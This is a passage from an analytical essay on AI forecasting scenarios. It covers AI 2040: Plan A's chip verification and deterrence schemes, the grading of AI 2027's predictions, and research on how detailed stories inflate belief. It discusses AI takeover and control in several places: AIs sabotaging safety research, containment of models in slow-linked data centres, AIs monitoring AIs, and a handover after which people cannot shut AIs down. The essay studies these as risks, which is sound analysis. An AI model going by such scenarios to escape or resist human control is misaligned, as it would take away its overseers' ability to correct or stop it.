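The laboratory staff see the dismissals only as sales. They don't see the builder's lost work, the low wages at the garden centre or the daughter's change of plan, and they will notice Dana's vote only if her candidate wins. Dana has also found that the fault still occurs outside the tests, which the staff need to know, but nobody has asked her to report it to the laboratory. Her account therefore contains evidence about safety as well as hardship.

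Neither version shows how many other families are in the same position. CitriniResearch's analyst can add up those families' spending, but then describes few of them individually. *Manna* follows a worker much like Dana, while Robinson uses many narrators in *The Ministry for the Future* so that readers see both officials and families.

### Do households change the outcome?

AI Futures Project's narrow viewpoint is accurate if takeoff is as fast as in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, with no national election in between. Even CitriniResearch expects high earners to keep spending for two or three quarters after they lose their jobs, which is about as long as the whole takeoff, so the important decisions would be over by the time Dana cancelled her kitchen.

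Consumers wouldn't necessarily slow AI down even if they had more time. In CitriniResearch's memo, consumer spending collapses, yet companies buy more AI than ever. Its author disagrees with AI Futures Project about what deserves attention, but nothing in the memo suggests that households could stop AI development by spending less. To stop it, they would have to act as voters or workers.

*AI 2027* contains some evidence that workers and customers could affect the course of events. In 2026 OpenBrain earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing alone, so it depends on investors who expect customers to keep paying. In early 2027 it also spends billions of dollars on people who record themselves doing long tasks to train Agent-2. The AI Futures Project puts this at about 20,000 full-time workers earning $100 an hour. These workers help to build the system that will replace others like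 them, but none of them appears as a character, and nobody in the story asks what would happen if they refused.

Rudolf gives people outside the laboratories a larger role because the managers and regulators in his scenario can delay the effects of AI for years. CitriniResearch does the same because its subject is the economy, where millions of separate decisions to save or sell add up to a crisis. Both viewpoints suit a slower transition, in which a government can lose an election over unemployment and its successor can change the rules for AI companies. A writer who expects such a transition but follows only executives and presidents will leave out some of its causes.

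The choice of viewpoint also affects how readers judge a policy. In *AI 2027*, officials weigh the risk of slowing down against the risk of losing to China, and the workers harmed by the race appear mostly through approval ratings. A reader could accept every forecast in the story and still underestimate that harm. It would be harder to overlook in *AI 2040: Plan A*, where only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan has to last through several presidential elections, and most voters will no longer earn a wage.

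## AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026): a transition written as a recommendation

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027*. In the story, the United States and China make a deal to delay superintelligence by ten years. Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say on the text, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario.

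### Why the forecasters wrote a plan

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, one company has enough of a lead to stop and replace its AI. AI Futures Project now expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead, and doesn't expect it to slow down voluntarily. Even if the AI were aligned, the few people in control of it could take over the world. Larsen told Axios that he wanted the transition to take perhaps a decade, "as opposed to just a single year".

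Kokotajlo thought it was worth recommending "what would actually be good" even to people who probably wouldn't listen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this remark in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, his survey of the responses.

Unlike the earlier scenario, AI 2040: Plan A assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten. The story can therefore explore how China might respond to a wise American policy, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a policy is.

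### From the 2028 election to the handover

In 2027 Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. The president proposes international cooperation in 2029, and China accepts. Its leaders also fear job losses and rogue AI, and an enforced tie suits them because China is behind in AI. Both countries stop training new models, though people can keep using existing ones. Most of the world joins the deal by the end of the year, forming a body called the Consortium.

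Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. The Consortium slows down whenever it lacks confidence that the next step is safe. Companies publish almost all their AI research, so outsiders can check what values they are putting into their systems. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which spreads power more widely. Finally, progress has to be reversible, so the Consortium prefers gains from bigger data centres, which a government can switch off, to gains from better algorithms, which nobody can recall once they are published.

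In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. This would be very valuable, but regulators rely on studying a model before its release, and a model that kept learning could pick up new abilities afterward. American regulators are alarmed, though their Chinese counterparts are content. The president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

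AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. For the next five years, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, whose network links are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and researchers build some misaligned systems to see what they do.

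In 2040 people begin to hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government to trusted AIs. The AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons, for example, while human leaders still make everyday policy. People can no longer shut the AIs down, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

Alexander explains why Plan A doesn't propose a much longer delay. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, and a secret project might eventually succeed. Training also gets cheaper, until anyone with a few scattered computers could build a dangerous system and inspectors couldn't find them all.

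### Counting the chips

The deal has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat, so it regulates hardware. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and large data centres need power supplies that are hard to hide. The scenario measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

The first declarations cover companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Their suppliers also publish sales figures, so analysts can compare the two sets of records. If a factory reported selling 50,000 chips and its customers reported buying 45,000, somebody would have to account for the other 5,000. Within a year, the count includes every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

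According to Hamamoto, about 1 percent of sales remain untraceable, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because owners had scrapped the chips. Analysts find half of the missing chips with satellite images. For the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Alexander puts the share of chips that governments could trace slightly lower, at 98.5 percent.

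The 2,800 figure implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining half a percent would be 1.4 million, or 140 times the purchase that triggered the first declarations. The scheme relies on a secret project being far slower than the open ones. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with 1 percent of the computing power would be 36 times slower. A real secret project would be slowed less, because it could read everyone else's published research. Alexander says the team calculated that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade.

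Governments also have to know what the declared chips are doing. In 2029 each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training a new model. Later, the chips go to licensed sites that both countries can inspect. The first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, according to an interview with Kokotajlo on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

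An independent report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also found that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its pessimistic assumptions make it good support for the general idea, but it supports the schedule less well because the devices in the story have to work within months. *Executive summary*, a reader's guide to the scenario, says that delays in this technology are expected to make the plan riskier and more expensive.

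A secret project could also save years by stealing a finished model. By January 2030, the Consortium is confident that it can prevent such theft. Larsen writes that this could happen later without harming the plan, but countries eventually need to agree on whether the theft is preventable.

### Data centres in Canada and Mongolia

By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, more than 200 times as many as in 2029. If the deal collapsed, a new race would therefore go much faster than the one the deal stopped. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, American and Canadian forces will try to seize the Chinese machines, so China will destroy its machines first. The United States will do the same in Mongolia for the same reason,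 and both countries will lose the hardware they could have used to race.

Mowshowitz quotes one reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the stated reason is that Canada is easy to invade. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its author's later comments raise a more serious problem. Radar can detect a missile launch, but whether a dangerous burst of AI progress was happening would be a matter of opinion among experts. A government might also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as believing that its rival's economy depended on them more. *Plan A* could avoid much of this by limiting the number of chips instead, and Larsen would like someone to write that version.

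### Work, income and space

By 2033 companies run 60 million AI agents continuously at 20 times human speed, and the agents do at least as much work as 1.2 billion people, according to a passage quoted in Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* In the version of the scenario that Hamamoto read in October, the employment rate falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. Real GDP grows by about 50 percent in 2032, whereas the American economy usually grows by about 3 percent a year. Kokotajlo gave more extreme figures in a July interview, with 85 percent growth by 2032–33 and 8 percent of Americans in work by 2036–37. The team has corrected the scenario since its launch, which may explain the difference.

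According to a footnote, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out at an average of 70 percent a year. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year and confine the fastest-growing industries to closely monitored zones, because a country that grew faster than its rival could soon overpower it.

In Plan A, companies pay for permits to run computers and robots, and most of the money goes to American adults as a "citizen's dividend". The dividend starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so the American payment grows from about 38 times theirs to 111 times. Plan A describes this gap as a concession to politics rather than as fair. The large sums exaggerate what people can buy. Robots make goods very cheap, but land becomes more expensive because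 its supply is fixed.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that people would live in new apartment buildings built by robots and feel incredibly wealthy. He expected old political factions to disappear and AIs to invent many of the ideas that replaced existing ideologies. The published summary of the interview describes the upheaval as "bewildering and scary", but possibly good. When Rodriguez asked whether people could keep up, he answered that society would change more slowly than the technology because humans would still think at their usual speed. His answer is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't explain how people without jobs would keep any power over the governments that pay them.

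*AI 2040* describes money and government in its end state more fully than *AI 2027* does in either of its endings. It spreads AI among many companies and divides authority between people and machines, rather than leaving a small committee in control. A supplement covers the kind of auction that would allocate galaxies. Alexander says the team kept such details out of the main story because it feared they would put off policymakers in Washington.

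The scenario gives much less attention to ordinary life, and mostly describes it in the 2030s, a period meant to be temporary. Readers learn what income people have in 2040, but little about how they spend their days or what they vote about. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, predicts that the real future will be harder for humans to understand than the story suggests.

### Testing a policy by writing it out

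"AI 2040: Plan A" argues that most AI policies fail a test it calls "scenario scrutiny", which is trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. It says few people apply the test because it might expose problems in their own proposals, and because applying it to a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little benefit.

The phone call in 2031 shows how the test can make a problem easy to find, even if it doesn't solve it. A shorter proposal might have said only that countries would agree on safety standards. Once the authors wrote a scene in which countries disagreed, they had to say who would decide, and they left it to two leaders yelling at each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that treaties usually provide a procedure for settling disputes, and asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the scenario's authors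 replied that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure.

A finished story is much weaker evidence that a plan would work, because its authors choose how everyone responds. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, criticised Plan A's "selective optimism" and found it hard to tell which events were goals and which were there for realism.

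The authors' estimates are more cautious than their story. The table gives the figures that Hamamoto took from one of the supplements. The first three columns of numbers are Eli Lifland's estimates, which assume that the United States tries each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five authors. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is better than the other plans in the table.

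| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of Chinese AI projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation only | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
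| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland thinks that even if governments attempted Plan A, the future would probably fall short of great. His estimates cover both good and poor attempts, while the story depicts one that succeeds.

Larsen wants other people to write competing scenarios. His suggestions include an indefinite halt, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) could supply the rules for one of them. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research leading toward superintelligence. Plan A would publish much of that research. By late July, Kokotajlo had already revised his own advice. He thought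 the United States should regulate its companies first and then invite China to adopt matching rules, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

### Objections from several directions

Many critics think neither government would agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China is unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections when it trails the United States in AI by only about eight months and leads in batteries, robots and electricity. The author who replied conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if it caught up, but thought the United States would then have more reason to want one. Mowshowitz compares the plan to Covid lockdowns and cash payments, which also looked politically impossible until shortly before they happened. Covid showed that governments can act drastically in an emergency, but it didn't require them to let a rival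 inspect their most valuable industry.

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". The same essay that criticised the phone call explains how this could happen. The inspection equipment could let governments read what people ask AI, and the plan guarantees full privacy on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or one in every 600,000 by 2034. A Plan A author replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a halt, and that the plan would still work with far more private computing. But a commenter asked why governments would agree to Plan A when they could agree to the same plan without the privacy guarantee. Plan A has no good answer to that, because the governments enforcing the deal would gain from leaving the guarantee out.

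Others think a slowdown would give up the benefits of AI. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok argued that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about making later models safe. Larsen replied that the plan allows rapid progress up to the level of top human experts and pauses only then. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario's growth figures support that. The figures won't persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, because they would see only the drawbacks of a slowdown. Vitalik Buterin, who isn't sure how near superintelligence is, suggested that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them take a slowdown seriously. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that people would keep the agreement, because they have ignored such warning signs before.

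Some critics fear that the plan isn't cautious enough. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that millions of expert-level AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He still called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and thought that attempting it might produce evidence that would persuade leaders to halt completely. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. He thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but a billion fast, trustworthy AIs might solve it in a few years.

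## How the forecasts compare with events up to November 2026

Both of Daniel Kokotajlo's stories give dates for their events, and readers and forecasters have now checked them against what happened. His 2021 post was most accurate about its first year. *AI 2027* mostly described the right kinds of events but dated them too early. However, according to a new estimate in November 2026, reality was ahead of the story on one important measure.

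### Thirty-five predictions from 2021

A LessWrong post, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), graded 35 predictions that Kokotajlo had made for 2022 to 2024. The grader judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were graded fully right, but only seven of the 16 for 2024 were.

The grader also rated how hard each prediction was, from things everyone already knew to things no trend pointed to. One of the most impressive was Kokotajlo's estimate of how much computation the largest training run would use by 2024. The worst included his claims that excitement about AI would fade that year and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Technical predictions generally did better than social ones, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate what AI could do. *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports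 to China in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than he predicted.

These counts are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland.

### How a pace multiplier works

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions to compare the pace of events with the scenario, as well as to check its accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated a pace multiplier for each measure. A multiplier of 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. This differs from the AI R&D progress multiplier, which compares research progress with and without AI.

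*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. That is about 0.19 times the predicted pace, if progress on the test is treated as linear.

Another way to measure pace is to compare predicted and actual dates. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. Growth that was predicted to take two months took six, so the pace was about 0.33 times the predicted one.

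In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as forecast. They averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent.

Takeoff in *AI 2027* fills the year 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending after 33. If events continue at the overall figure of 65 percent of the story's pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, and takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

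In July they raised the overall pace to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. By then the team had dropped some expired predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement since February may come from leaving out a prediction that was far off.

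### Hits, misses and who does the grading

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the story's qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI assistants that could order a meal or book a trip had appeared in 2025 but struggled to attract users, while coding agents were becoming much more useful to programmers.

The story's forecasts for the middle of 2026 were less accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI research into one effort, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of this. American companies also had weaker security than the story's OpenBrain. The team's largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the team was using. The team still thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether the survey was a poor measure. A commenter trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly notice others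 who care about it. A team member agreed that readers should generally prefer the chosen measure to the team's impressions.

That exchange shows the main weakness of self-grading, which is that the authors themselves decide which sentences count as predictions, how to read the vague ones, and when a measure has failed. They publish a spreadsheet of the numerical results, so others can at least check the calculations.

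*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as a month behind. The scenario was published in April, so five months of predicted progress had taken about six, roughly 0.8 times the predicted pace. The post also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

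Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* warns against drawing strong conclusions from such results. Two people who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the scores are weak evidence about it.

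### The authors change their minds

The team's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Most of the updates are about an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The November update is about a more demanding milestone from the original story, the superhuman AI researcher.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
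|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. The length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than they had thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one.

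In August the team began using a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier because it also drew on other methods.

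The date depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift. Anthropic's employees had put their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, and starting from 1.1 would delay the date until about October 2029. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

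### METR's estimate in November

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI.

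Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the whole case.

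Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared METR's result with *AI 2027*. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Multiplied by a factor of about 1.15 from everything else, this would roughly double the pace. The AI speed-up alone put events five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

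All the update's authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In the original story, it arrives in August 2027. The authors' simplest extrapolation gave July or September 2027, while most of their other simple methods gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. They wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 were right, AI's share would be only about 1.3, and much or all of the five-month lead would disappear.

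Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, went further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Behind schedule and ahead of it

The August grade and METR's estimate can both be correct. The grade mostly measured how far AI had come since April 2025, while METR estimated how fast one company was moving in autumn 2026. AI development could have fallen behind the forecast early on and still be moving faster than forecast later. The grade also included revenue, company valuations and public attention, which don't have to rise in step with research.

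Uplift scored far below the other measures in August, yet the November estimate of a closely related quantity was ahead of the story. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR trial found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down, so AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of where uplift had started. One of its members explained in a comment that uplift in late 2025 was about where the team had once thought it was at the beginning of the year. Uplift had risen, but it was still near the story's starting point.

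The same data can also give a different result depending on which version of a forecast they are compared with. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model. Its growth was 0.66 times the pace of the faster curve they had mistakenly put on a graph.

### Why novels need a different test

The same arithmetic can produce a score for *Manna*. In the early text of Marshall Brain's story, software manages restaurant workers from May 2010, nearly seven years after readers first shared the story. Burger King was testing a much weaker headset assistant in February 2026, more than 22 years after the story was first shared, so the pace would be about 0.3. In *Accelerando*, Microsoft has been broken up and lobsters' minds run in software in roughly the 2010s. In late 2026, Microsoft was still one company and nobody had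 uploaded a lobster's mind.

These scores are a poor measure of either book. Brain's argument about shared work records does not depend on dates, whereas *AI 2027* without its dates would leave much less to grade. Neither novelist gave probabilities, and Stross exaggerated partly to be funny.

Grading a novel in hindsight also makes it easy to count only the successes. *Accelerando* contains so many inventions that some were likely to come true, and readers who recognise Manfred's software helpers in today's AI agents may forget the uploaded lobsters, which have not. Counting selectively is harder when a forecaster has put claims and dates on record beforehand. With a novel, it is more useful to ask whether its causes would produce its effects, such as whether pooling workers' records would push down wages, than to count its successes.

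### What early accuracy says about the endings

Because *AI 2027* describes the transition month by month, readers could start checking it within weeks. But its two endings share the same history until October 2027, so everything that has come true so far fits both equally well. The story was right about coding agents, but that gives a reader who thought the race ending was twice as likely as the slowdown ending no reason to change that ratio.

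The early chapters extend trends in computing power and test scores, while the later ones, including the endings, depend on an AI's goals. In *50* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals the AIs have in the story. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade alignment the way they grade a test score. Good behavior by a model in 2026 would be consistent with either ending.

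*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its American rivals, but in February 2026 AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. This mistake counts against the slowdown ending in particular, because OpenBrain needs its lead to have time to replace Agent-4.

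## What such stories do to their readers: experiments and cases

Scenario writers add detail because it forces them to say how one event leads to another. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though adding an event cannot make it more likely. Readers of a careful forecast may therefore be more confident in its plot than the people who wrote it.

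### Ten likely steps

A story with ten steps has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true in full if each step is 80 percent likely once all the earlier ones have happened.

The table gives the chance that a whole story comes true for different numbers of steps.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Three steps | Eight steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 60% |
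| 80% | 51% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

A forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time at each step of a ten-step story gets the whole story right only about 60 percent of the time. Most readers don't multiply these probabilities, and they find the story more convincing because each event explains the next.

### Floods, invasions and motives

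The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known experiments on this mistake in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single and outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When they asked another group which of the two they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent still chose the worse bet.

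Two of their other experiments are closer to scenario forecasting. In April 1982, they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and gave it an average chance of 2.2 percent. The others considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and gave it an average chance of 3.1 percent, although an earthquake there is only one of many ways such a flood could happen.

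Three months later, Tversky and Kahneman repeated the test with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and completely suspend relations with the United States that year. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

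Tversky and Kahneman thought people found it easier to judge whether an invasion would lead to a break in relations than to judge whether both would happen. The first probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate of the second. Motives have a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a convicted smuggler who was under investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the researchers added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50 percent did.

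A more charitable explanation of the forecasters' answers is that those who were asked only about the break in relations may not have thought of Poland. Learning about a plausible route to a crisis is a good reason to think the crisis more likely. The two averages can't both be right, but the first group's may have been too low rather than the second's too high. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* who had never considered that an AI might sabotage safety research could reasonably become more worried. But that reader would be wrong to think the whole plot more likely than the loss of control it leads to.

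Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but they thought using them as the main way to judge probability could be "highly misleading". They also found that people make fewer of these mistakes when they think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Readers could try this with a scenario by imagining 100 futures and asking how many still match it after each chapter.

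### Imagining an election

Picturing an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 US presidential election, in which 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the exercise was hypothetical.

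In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. Carroll also asked some students in both experiments to explain the imagined outcome, but explaining it had no additional effect.

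These were small experiments, and the football result was mixed. But *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such research, found that people who imagine or explain a possibility generally become more confident that it is true. The review argues that they temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know, which makes them less likely to consider alternatives.

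This applies to authors as well as readers. When Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, he treated each finished year as fact before starting the next, which is almost exactly the task in these experiments. The *AI 2027* team had some protection because it discarded many drafts and watched players take the same starting point in different directions, whereas most readers see only the published version.

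### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that *AI 2027* reminded him of the Linda problem. He thought the scenario was a very effective thriller but a poor forecast, "a house of improbable longshots". To show why, he supposed that it needed eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, which he considered generous. The chance of all eight would then be about 1 in 26 billion.

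Marcus gives all eight steps the same 5 percent chance instead of estimating each separately, and the result depends almost entirely on that figure. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the answer would be 17 percent, about four billion times as high. The steps also aren't independent, because a company whose AI can do all its programming has a much better chance of automating the rest of its research. METR's findings at Anthropic contradict Marcus's expectation that AI agents that help with research would remain error-prone demonstrations for years.

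His general point holds even though the numbers are bad. Eli Lifland gave the AIs' particular goals in the story a 10 or 20 percent chance, so the complete plot can't be more likely than that, even if everything else in it is certain.

Marcus also complained that the team had not seriously analysed the alternatives, and that its graphs and citations made fiction look like science. In a newsletter article, *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, Canducci (2025) similarly called the scenario "speculative fiction" presented as rigorous analysis. The physicist titotal's criticism of the timeline model partly supports this complaint. The older essay *Conjunction Fallacy* uses the Istanbul experiment to warn against futurists in general, and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

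### What the plot can lose

Kokotajlo has never claimed that the full plot was likely. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that it was "just one particular scenario", a best guess that could turn out too fast or too slow, and that he already thought 2028 more likely than 2027. These caveats answer the charge that the team believed every step, but they don't help readers who remember only the story.

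A better defence is that the main conclusion may not need every step. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 and a whistleblower goes to the newspapers, but OpenBrain could still build an AI it can't control if neither event happened. Suppose only three of a story's ten steps are necessary for its outcome, and the other seven affect only who is involved and when. If each step is 80 percent likely, the outcome is 51 percent likely and the full story 11 percent. The same outcome might also happen in ways the story leaves out, such as the gradual loss of control that Paul Christiano described.

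How much this defence helps depends on the conclusion. To conclude that companies might soon lose control of their AI, a reader needs only a few steps from the story. Extinction in 2030 also requires the AI to want people dead and to succeed in killing them, and Max Harms and Kaveh each doubted one of those steps. An author who uses this defence should say which steps are necessary, because otherwise critics can refute one event after another without affecting the conclusion.

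Marcus argued that a delay in any step would push back everything after it. That is true if the later steps take as long as they do in the story, but they could go faster. Events in 2025 ran behind the scenario, yet by November 2026 AI seemed to be speeding up research more than the authors had forecast.

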